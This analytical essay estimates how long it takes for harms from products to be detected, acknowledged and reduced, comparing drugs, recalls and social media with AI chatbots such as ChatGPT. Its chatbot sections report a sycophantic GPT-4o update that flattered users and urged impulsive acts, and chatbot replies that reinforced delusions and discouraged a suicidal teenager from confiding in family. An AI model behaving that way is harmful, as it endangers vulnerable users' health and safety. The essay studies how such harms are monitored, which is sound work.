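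*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 365 adolescents in the six weeks before the limit began. Those who had used social media, or had started younger, had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Because the survey took place before the limit, it cannot show whether removing accounts helps, and confounding may explain the link. Only a quarter of the social media users planned to stop completely, which foreshadowed the evasion that followed.

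### Remedies compared

The Australian limit technically has a reduction lag of about three months, because account ownership had fallen by the first survey. That is misleading without knowing how far ownership fell. The table gives the size of each fall where someone has measured it.

| Remedy | Who must act | How fast exposure fell | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Vioxx | Merck | Sales ended at once, and most home supplies would have run out in about a month | Heart risk from some replacement drugs |
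| Warnings about antidepressants | Doctors and patients | Adolescents' use was 31% below trend by the second year | Most use, and possibly some untreated depression |
| Recall of the Galaxy Note 7 | Owners, then Samsung | Over 93% of US phones returned in eight weeks | Under 7% of phones, which an update stopped from charging |
| Recalls of cribs and strollers, 2010–2011 | Owners | 15% of units sold corrected, or 20% of those still in use | Unknown, because some owners discarded theirs |
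| Recall of the Rock 'n Play | Owners | Unknown, but reported deaths fell from about nine a year to two | At least eight later deaths |
| Australia's age limit | Platforms | Children with accounts down by a fifth in about three months, and users down by a twentieth | 42% of children aged 10 to 15 with accounts, and 82% using the platforms |

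## AI chatbots measured by the same dates

A chatbot's maker can change it for every user overnight, but first has to learn of any harm, and people usually talk to chatbots in private. The best-documented harms concern mental health. Some users have developed delusions that a chatbot reinforced, some have become emotionally dependent on one, and some have killed themselves after conversations that, according to their families, encouraged suicide. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

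### Adoption since 2022

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). CTV News reports that it reached 900 million in late February 2026, and that on July 31 OpenAI announced more than a billion active users across all its products. OpenAI's latest figure, given at a press briefing, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, over 100 million of them paying. The source is DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a December 2026 Bloomberg story.

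That is an average gain of about 25 million users a month over four years, compared with 18 million a month for Facebook in the year to June 2012. The true number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI says it may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once.

If use grew steadily between the published figures, people have accumulated nearly 2 billion person-years of weekly ChatGPT use, compared with about 7.3 million person-years of Vioxx use by Americans. But the published figures count someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day.

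### Early warnings

OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the company was supplying a language model to Replika, an app that let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), quotes her as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

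In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Belgian newspaper La Libre published an early report of a death linked to a chatbot. A man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app, Chai. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, in one of the first lawsuits over such a death.

OpenAI was warned in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Until then, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators had searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company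 may therefore have had evidence of the problem in its records well before the emails arrived.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Outsiders counting these posts could have noticed the change in use almost as it happened, but the posts do not show that harm was growing.

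### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a markedly more sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some users reported that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. Users tend to rate agreeable replies highly, and the company believes that adding their ratings, along with other changes, weakened the part of the score that had kept sycophancy in check.

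OpenAI then tried the new version on a small share of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. A competitor, Anthropic, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call."

Complaints began at once. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted five days, compared with the two weeks Samsung took to recall the Galaxy Note 7 and the more than five years Merck took to withdraw Vioxx.

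However, the restored version had a similar fault, as Samsung's replacement phones did. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

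The speed of the withdrawal also doesn't show how quickly other faults would be noticed. Dai and colleagues note that sycophancy affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots, so thousands of people publicized it. A fault that affects a few people in long private conversations doesn't get that attention. Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in the same month as the update after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. Its replies sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The case became widely known only in August, when his parents sued OpenAI.

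### What OpenAI acknowledged

In its May 2, 2025 explanation, OpenAI said that sycophantic behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it did not say that anyone had been hurt. Landymore reported in Futurism that for more than a month afterward, the company gave the same stock reply to questions about users' delusions. In early August, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency." After the Raine lawsuit later that month, it added that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

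In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had failed to recognize delusions in users. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed this as an admission that ChatGPT was harming vulnerable users, but OpenAI had not said that ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions. Merck's 2002 label change was similarly limited. August 2025 still seems a fair date for acknowledgement, because OpenAI publicly accepted that its product had responded badly to people in danger.

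| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Emails to OpenAI's leaders, March 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| Acknowledgement | March 2025 | OpenAI's statement, August 2025 | 5 months |
| Reduction | August 2025 | No measured fall in use or injuries by December 2026 | At least 16 months |

Other starting points give quite different results. If GPT-4o was more dangerous than older models, it is reasonable to count from its release, which shortens the detection lag to ten months. If the Belgian report counts as the first signal for chatbots in general, detection took four months and acknowledgement nearly two and a half years. The release date of the product that harmed people is also debatable, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o's personality five times in its first year, whereas a drug keeps the same chemical formula while it is on the market.

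### From a small percentage to a million people

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Multiplying its percentages by the number of weekly users gives the number of people:

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million users | Out of 1.2 billion users |
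|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the percentages have not changed since 2025. The rows cannot be added because one person may show several signs. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because many of the same people probably appear in more than one week.

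Some of these people may not be in crisis. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some conversations wrongly. Suppose 700 in every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90 percent of them, or 630. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people, so most of the people flagged would not have these signs.

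The people in crisis might have been in crisis without ChatGPT. In American government surveys, roughly 1.5 percent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each had such a plan for five weeks, about 0.14 percent of adults would have one in any given week (1.5 × 5/52), almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The match is partly luck, because five weeks is a guess and many people would never tell a chatbot. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary rates of suicidal planning could produce a number as large as 1.2 million.

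OpenAI's percentages do not show how many of these crises ChatGPT caused, worsened or relieved. If using ChatGPT raised the risk of a suicidal crisis by 10 percent, about 109,000 of the 1.2 million people would not have been in crisis that week without it. If it lowered the risk by 10 percent, about 133,000 more people would have been in crisis without it.

### Evidence about cause

Individual cases provide some evidence that the percentages cannot. By November 2025, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Transcripts record what the chatbot wrote in such conversations, whereas a doctor treating a heart attack cannot see what Vioxx did in the patient's arteries. ChatGPT wrote to one New York accountant, for example, that he was living in a computer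 simulation. A transcript like this can show that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but not whether the person would have become ill anyway. The cases also cannot give a rate, because they are only the ones that reporters happened to find.

The main experiment on ordinary users came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose researchers recruited 981 people in late 2024 to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. They expected the more humanlike voice to increase emotional attachment, but it made no clear difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

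That last result is a correlation. The researchers assigned the voice at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot longer. Surveys of social media have the same weakness. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all was harmful. With about 330 people in each voice or text group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, nearly four times the improvement among people who quit Facebook in the Meta experiment.

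Experiments on sycophancy give stronger evidence, but about outcomes much milder than psychosis. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants had a short conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. This supports OpenAI's account of the April update, in which users preferred a version that was worse for them.

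Randomized trials are unlikely to show whether chatbots cause the most serious harms. Detecting a doubling from 0.07 to 0.14 percent would take about 34,000 people in each group, by the same rule of thumb used for social media trials. Giving a sycophantic chatbot to people at risk of psychosis would also be unethical.

### Fewer bad replies

In October 2025, OpenAI also reported the first measured improvement. An updated version of GPT-5 gave 65 percent fewer replies that broke the company's guidelines in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide than the August 15 version did, and about 80 percent fewer in conversations showing emotional reliance. Clinicians reviewing difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time about which replies were undesirable.

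Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This matters because people who become delusional or dependent tend to have long conversations.

Exposure has risen by half since October 2025, and none of this shows that injuries have fallen. If bad replies became 65 percent rarer and conversations grew in line with the number of users, the total number of bad replies would have fallen by a little under half (0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525 of the earlier total). Nobody has measured how much harm those replies were doing, so it is unknown whether fewer people were harmed.

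Some users disliked the change and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. A chatbot company may gain from the same habits that signal dependence, whereas Fisher-Price gained nothing when a baby spent longer in its sleeper.

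### The states' lawsuits

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. By then there were dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which notes that all eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

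The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values.

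OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules that apply to the whole industry instead of one company. According to OpenAI figures also reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information or similar purposes.

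The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but not about those in the lawsuits. If 1 percent of teenagers spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average.

The suits rely on consumer protection laws, so the states can argue that OpenAI misled people about safety without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Like the Meta cases, they may therefore reveal more about what the company knew than about how many people it harmed.

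### Counting incidents from the news

No regulator collects reports of injuries from chatbots as the FDA does for drugs. The nearest equivalents are databases built mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to extract incidents from news outlets around the world and has cataloged more than 17,000.

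*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such counts cannot measure risk. The number of incidents in a database depends on how dangerous each hour of use is, how much people use the product, and how likely someone is to report an incident. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and has 1.2 billion now. Reports of harm should therefore have risen 2.4-fold even if ChatGPT were no more dangerous and journalists were no more interested.

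Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from epidemiology, where officials often have to act on incomplete counts. They sort each type of AI harm into one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. To do this, they correct the counts for late reporting, divide them by a measure of exposure and adjust for media attention.

The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision and the number of miles driven. The AI Incident Database listed only 75 incidents involving these cars from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days and no incidents in 57 percent of months. Even with the corrections, the news-based counts were not good enough for a statistical model to determine the phase by itself, and the researchers recommend that a panel of experts decide, with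 the option of using the model's results.

Chatbots would be harder to classify. A harm is in the rapid-expansion phase if incidents are growing faster than use, but there is no public measure of chatbot use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), the researchers had to estimate exposure from how many programmers had bookmarked the relevant software.

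Social media posts can give earlier warning than news stories. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts made between January 2025 and June 2026. They found complaints missing from expert lists of harms, including grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. In a check of 100 posts, about 30 percent of those the model had selected were not about AI harms, although a later step was meant to remove such errors. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and many posts express worries instead of describing injuries. Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes chatbots.

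Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system in which anyone affected by an AI product could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports and act when a pattern emerged. They model it partly on the American system for reporting vaccine reactions. The company could run the system itself, but an outside body would be better placed to publish a pattern the company did not want to discuss.

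Like voluntary reporting in medicine, such a system would probably detect distinctive harms much better than common ones. A family is likely to suspect the chatbot if a relative believes it has chosen him for a mission, but may not if he gradually stops seeing his friends.

### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the office has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026. Separate rules require companies to monitor "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, after release and to report serious incidents to national authorities. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk requirements until as late as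 December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

The United States has no federal equivalent for chatbots. Two California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. One requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it targets catastrophes and loss of control, so one user's suicide would not normally count. The other requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, those operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, a count that would leave out any crisis the chatbot failed to detect.

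In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for evidence that organizations comply with duties like these when AI systems fail. They searched reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams and deliberate misuse, for keywords that suggested compliance. Among incidents to which the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems would apply, 82.9 percent showed no evidence that anyone had made a formal report. The organization's own monitoring had detected the problem in only 24 of the 480 incidents (5 percent). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest.

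The 82.9 percent is not a rate of lawbreaking, because the duty was not in force for most of the period and a company may have filed a report that no journalist mentioned. The 5 percent is probably too low, because problems that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely reach the news.

Mumtaz and colleagues emphasize that 87.5 percent of internally detected incidents met the EU's monitoring requirement at least partly, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. They caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that their evidence for monitoring included how an incident was detected, so internal detection would have raised the compliance score almost by definition.

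### The missing data

ChatGPT has enough users to reveal even a small effect on suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so about 108,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Detecting a 5 percent increase over this rate takes 40 million person-years, by the formula used earlier for painkillers and heart attacks, and ChatGPT's users accumulate that much in about 12 days.

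The calculation cannot be done because no one can match records of ChatGPT use with records of deaths. OpenAI knows how long each account spends talking to ChatGPT and about what, but usually not what happens to the person afterward. Hospitals and death registries don't record who used a chatbot. The background rate is also uncertain because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age, country and probably mental health.

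The methods used to study Vioxx would deal with some of this. With users' consent, or under strict privacy rules, a research team could run the same case-control and case-crossover comparisons on people admitted to hospital with psychosis, using chat logs in place of prescriptions. People often talk more to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill, so the team would need to look at what the chatbot wrote as well as how long each person used it. OpenAI changed its model on known dates. If admissions among heavy users rose after the March 2025 update and fell after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, the pattern would be harder to explain by the users' own characteristics.

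## How well these precedents serve for forecasting AI harms

Nobody can yet measure how many people chatbots have harmed, so forecasts of how long it will take to recognize those harms have to rely on other technologies. Many writers on AI safety use transport as the precedent. Medicines, household products and social media are probably a better guide than transport to injuries among chatbot users, but a worse guide to accidents and sudden disasters.

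### How transport became safer

Flying and driving became much safer over several decades. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies air safety, estimates that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 in 2023.

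Air crashes are hard to miss, and it is clear that a crash killed its victims without comparing passengers' death rates with a background rate. Airlines also know how many flights they operate. Specialist investigators work out the cause of a crash and publish it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) attributes much of aviation's progress to these shared records. Airlines and authorities also exchange reports of less serious events, which European law makes mandatory, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). American pilots who do something unsafe by mistake can report it and keep their licenses, according to MIT's *Stratospheric safety standards*.

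Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that the investigators are independent of the airlines and the regulators. Without that independence, airlines would tend to suppress reports and regulators might politicize them.

Road safety improved less smoothly. The number of cars in the United States grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to 23 million in 1930, but Congress did not authorize federal safety standards for them until 1966. People knew that crashes killed, but they disagreed about how far to blame the design of cars rather than their drivers.

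### Why medicines and household products may be closer to AI

Cars took decades to spread, while ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within about a year. A European Environment Agency report, summarized by PreventionWeb, warns that people now adopt technologies so quickly that risks can spread faster than society can respond. When adoption is fast, each year of delay in acknowledging a harm exposes far more people.

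The injuries are also scattered. A plane crash kills many people in one place, but chatbot users have their crises separately, usually at home. People who never use chatbots have similar crises, which makes any link to chatbots harder to recognize. Doctors had the same difficulty with heart attacks among Vioxx users.

No agency routinely investigates injuries linked to chatbots, and *From Incidents to Insights* notes that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's investigators. Those investigators can take the flight recorders after a crash, but chat logs normally stay with the company unless a user shares them or a court demands them, much as Merck kept the results of unpublished trials.

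Aviation companies can also fail to act on what they know. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* uses Boeing as a warning about AI companies. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered flight-control software that pushed their noses down. Yet regulators around the world grounded the plane within five months of the first crash, while Merck took more than four years to withdraw Vioxx after the VIGOR trial.

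Several researchers have compared AI with medicines. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that voluntary reporting will miss or delay signals about medical AI tools, as it does for drugs. Ansari recommends drug-style surveillance for AI systems in use and aviation-style investigation for incidents. He considers banks' transaction monitoring closest in structure to monitoring AI use, which also consists of many small transactions spread across many providers and users. He finds that none of the three approaches fits AI exactly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes other researchers who draw on nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance together.

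Most of these writers want to design rules for AI, so it makes sense for them to borrow the best parts of several systems. A forecaster needs cases in which similar conditions determined how long people took to recognize the harms. Aviation may be the best model of how society should investigate AI harms, but it is a poor basis for predicting how soon anyone will acknowledge them while AI has no comparable system for investigation.

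### Objections to the comparison

AI companies have records of conversations and can replace a model in days, whereas Fisher-Price had to rely on letters from parents and could not alter the sleepers it had sold. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within five days. But these records help only if someone searches them for the right problem, and OpenAI's investigators were not looking for psychological distress before 2025. The blog post *The corrosive spread of tech company mentality* (2025) objects that technology companies substitute upgrades for exhaustive testing before release.

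Fast updates to AI systems should shorten the lag in reducing harms, but they may do little to speed up acknowledgement of those harms. Early detection may not help much either. Onakpoya and colleagues found that when doctors reported a drug's harm soon after launch, withdrawal did not follow the report any faster.

Another objection is that clinical trials eliminate many drugs with frequent, obvious harms before sale, so the harms that remain are unusually hard to see. AI products face less testing, so more of their harms may be obvious and quickly recognized. This is a good reason to expect a shorter average lag for AI than for drugs, but it does not apply to household products. Most of those also go on sale without a regulator's approval, yet the Rock 'n Play stayed on the market for almost ten years.

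AI is also general-purpose and changes often. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* argues that what needs testing before release therefore keeps changing, and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in a drug or an aircraft. A forecaster can handle the variety of uses by considering each harm separately, such as delusions or emotional dependence. Frequent changes are harder to allow for. They may remove a harm before anyone documents it, but they also let a company reply that a study concerns a model it no longer offers. The main study of Facebook's arrival at colleges appeared in 2022 and examined a version that was by then more than 14 years out of date.

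Medical devices may be a closer precedent for a product that changes over time. *Regulatory Science Innovation* reports that the FDA cleared nearly two-thirds of AI medical software through a route that relies on similarity to an earlier device. After several such clearances, a device may differ considerably from the one regulators first examined thoroughly.

These precedents are least useful for forecasting sudden catastrophes. If an AI system caused a disaster in an afternoon, people would recognize the harm at once, so the years it took to withdraw Vioxx would be irrelevant. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) compares such a disaster to the breakup of the space shuttle in 1986. It sets aside the debate about superintelligence and recommends applying existing safety standards to AI in medical devices, aircraft and industrial machinery.

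Even a sudden disaster can follow earlier warnings. Engineers had found damaged seals on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, so the delay between a warning and a decision mattered there too. Past cases may therefore help predict whether an organization will act on warnings, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The history of transport doesn't help much with estimating that likelihood either, because airlines learned from a long series of crashes, none of which threatened society as a whole.

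The choice of reference class should depend on the harm. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is like other road accidents, in that the maker may dispute who was to blame but not that someone was hurt. A chatbot that worsens a user's psychosis is more like a drug that causes heart attacks.

### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended and then treating them as typical. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in most case histories in its two reports on early warnings, people were warned of a real harm and did not act. Someone who reads only such histories will think early warnings are usually right.

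Suppose companies release 1,000 products, 50 of which are harmful. Critics warn early about 45 of the harmful products and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the harmful products will find that 90 percent of them had an early warning. But only 45 of the 235 warnings, or 19 percent, are correct. Studying the harmful products more closely will not reveal the 190 warnings about harmless ones.

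The same problem affects conclusions about how companies behave. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) describes a pattern in which an industry first disputes the evidence, then argues that there is too much uncertainty to regulate, and finally says that the market will provide safety. Merck and Fisher-Price did dispute the evidence, but the maker of a harmless product would too, and would be right, so a denial is only weak evidence of harm.

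The cohort study by Doernberg and colleagues avoids part of this problem by starting from a full list of approved drugs. There is no comparable list of AI products, or of the alarms people have raised about them.

### Alarms that proved unfounded

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. For its first report (2001), the European Environment Agency had asked industry representatives for examples and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases, mostly from critics of regulation, and confirmed only four: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science on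 another third was unsettled.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. But their count of four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate, because they counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was not real. They excluded the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism because no government had restricted the vaccine, even though the claim reduced vaccination among British children.

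They excluded the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for the same reason. *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014) reports that up to a quarter of pregnant American women took it at its peak. From the late 1960s, letters in medical journals linked it to birth defects, and law firms later ran publicity campaigns against it. In 1980, an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies. Eleven found no link, and two suggested a weak link to heart defects and cleft palate. The committee unanimously concluded that the data did not show an association, but more than 300 lawsuits were pending by 1983, when the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Insurance was costing the company $10 million a year, and the drug brought in only $13 million.

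Later evidence supported the committee. Two analyses, pooling 17 and 27 studies, found that Bendectin does not cause birth defects, and the national rate of birth defects did not fall after the withdrawal. If the drug had doubled the risk for the quarter of women who took it, the national rate should have fallen by a fifth. A 10 percent increase in risk among users would have changed the national rate by only about 2 percent, which would be easy to miss, so the pooled studies are the better evidence against a small effect.

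Hospital stays for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. At about 3.7 million births a year, the increase amounts to roughly 30,000 extra stays annually. The rise may have had other causes, but *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* notes that Canada, where the drug stayed on sale, had no similar trend. American women had no approved drug for the condition for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination under a new name.

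Bendectin shows why litigation is an unreliable sign of harm. It drew hundreds of lawsuits and its maker withdrew it, so by those criteria it would look like Vioxx. Lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies are likewise a reason to examine a claim, but not proof that it is true.

Silicone breast implants are a less clear case. The FDA restricted them in 1992 after women reported symptoms resembling autoimmune disease, and lifted the restriction 14 years later. Many studies had found no link with connective-tissue diseases, in which the immune system often attacks the body's own tissues, but some were too small to provide strong evidence. In an Australian study described in *Systemic Sclerosis and Silicone Breast Implant*, four of 251 women with the disease scleroderma (1.59 percent) had implants, compared with five of 289 women without it (1.73 percent).

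A pooled analysis in 2000 also found no evidence that the implants caused disease. According to *Two hundreds cases of ASIA syndrome following silicone implants*, the analysis left out a study of 10,830 patients because their illnesses were self-reported, and including it would have produced a statistically significant relative risk of 1.3. *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders* describes a later comparison of 24,652 women with implants and 98,604 without. Those with implants were about 45 percent more likely to have an autoimmune or rheumatic diagnosis, but they may also have seen doctors more often, which would produce more diagnoses. *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation* (Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla, 2024) still describes the link as contentious. The original claims of a large danger were probably wrong, but a small increase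 in risk remains possible.

Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms mostly cost money, that regulators can correct them quickly, and that they do less damage where people have alternatives. Women could still choose saline implants while silicone ones were restricted, but Bendectin had no approved substitute and was unavailable for a generation. The swine flu campaign cost $135 million, vaccinated 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and caused some deaths.

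A mistaken alarm about chatbots could deprive lonely or ill people of something that helps them. A company could restore a withdrawn model within a day, but fear of lawsuits might keep the model off the market long after evidence showed the alarm was mistaken, as with Bendectin.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a widely used AI product causes a serious harm, and someone has just documented the first sign of it. How likely is the maker or a regulator to publicly acknowledge the harm within two years, and within five?

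Onakpoya and colleagues found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was three years. A quarter of the withdrawals came in the same year as the report, and three-quarters came within eight years. Linear interpolation between those points gives an estimate of about 42 percent of withdrawals within two years and 60 percent within five. In their separate study of drugs withdrawn because of deaths, the two-year figure was somewhat higher, at 53 percent.

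For household products, Public Citizen's *New Study Shows Deadly Delays in Notification of Dangerous, Defective Products* covers 46 cases in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission had fined a company for reporting a hazard late. On average, the companies took 993 days to tell the commission after learning of the defect. Lincoln, in *Hazardous Waits*, adds that the commission typically took nearly seven more months to tell the public, for a total of about 3.3 years. An average alone does not give the chance of acknowledgement by a particular date. If that chance is the same in every year, the probability of acknowledgement within t years is

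1 − e^(−t/3.3)

which gives 45 percent for two years and 78 percent for five.

Social media provides little more than one case. If the US Surgeon General's advisory counts as acknowledgement, the lag was seven or 12 years, depending on which signal is treated as the first. Taking ten years as a rough median, and again assuming a constant chance each year, the probability of acknowledgement within t years of the first signal is 1 − 2^(−t/10), or 13 percent within two years and 29 percent within five.

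These figures include only harms that someone eventually acknowledged or punished. Nobody knows how many unacknowledged harms are missing. Each probability has to be multiplied by three-quarters if there is one missing harm for every three recorded, and halved if there are as many missing harms as recorded ones. The table shows the results for different weights on the three groups.

| Weight on drugs, household products and social media | None missing: 2 years / 5 years | A quarter missing: 2 years / 5 years | Half missing: 2 years / 5 years |
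|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 40% / 65% | 30% / 49% | 20% / 33% |
| Equal | 33% / 56% | 25% / 42% | 17% / 28% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 25% / 45% | 19% / 34% | 13% / 23% |

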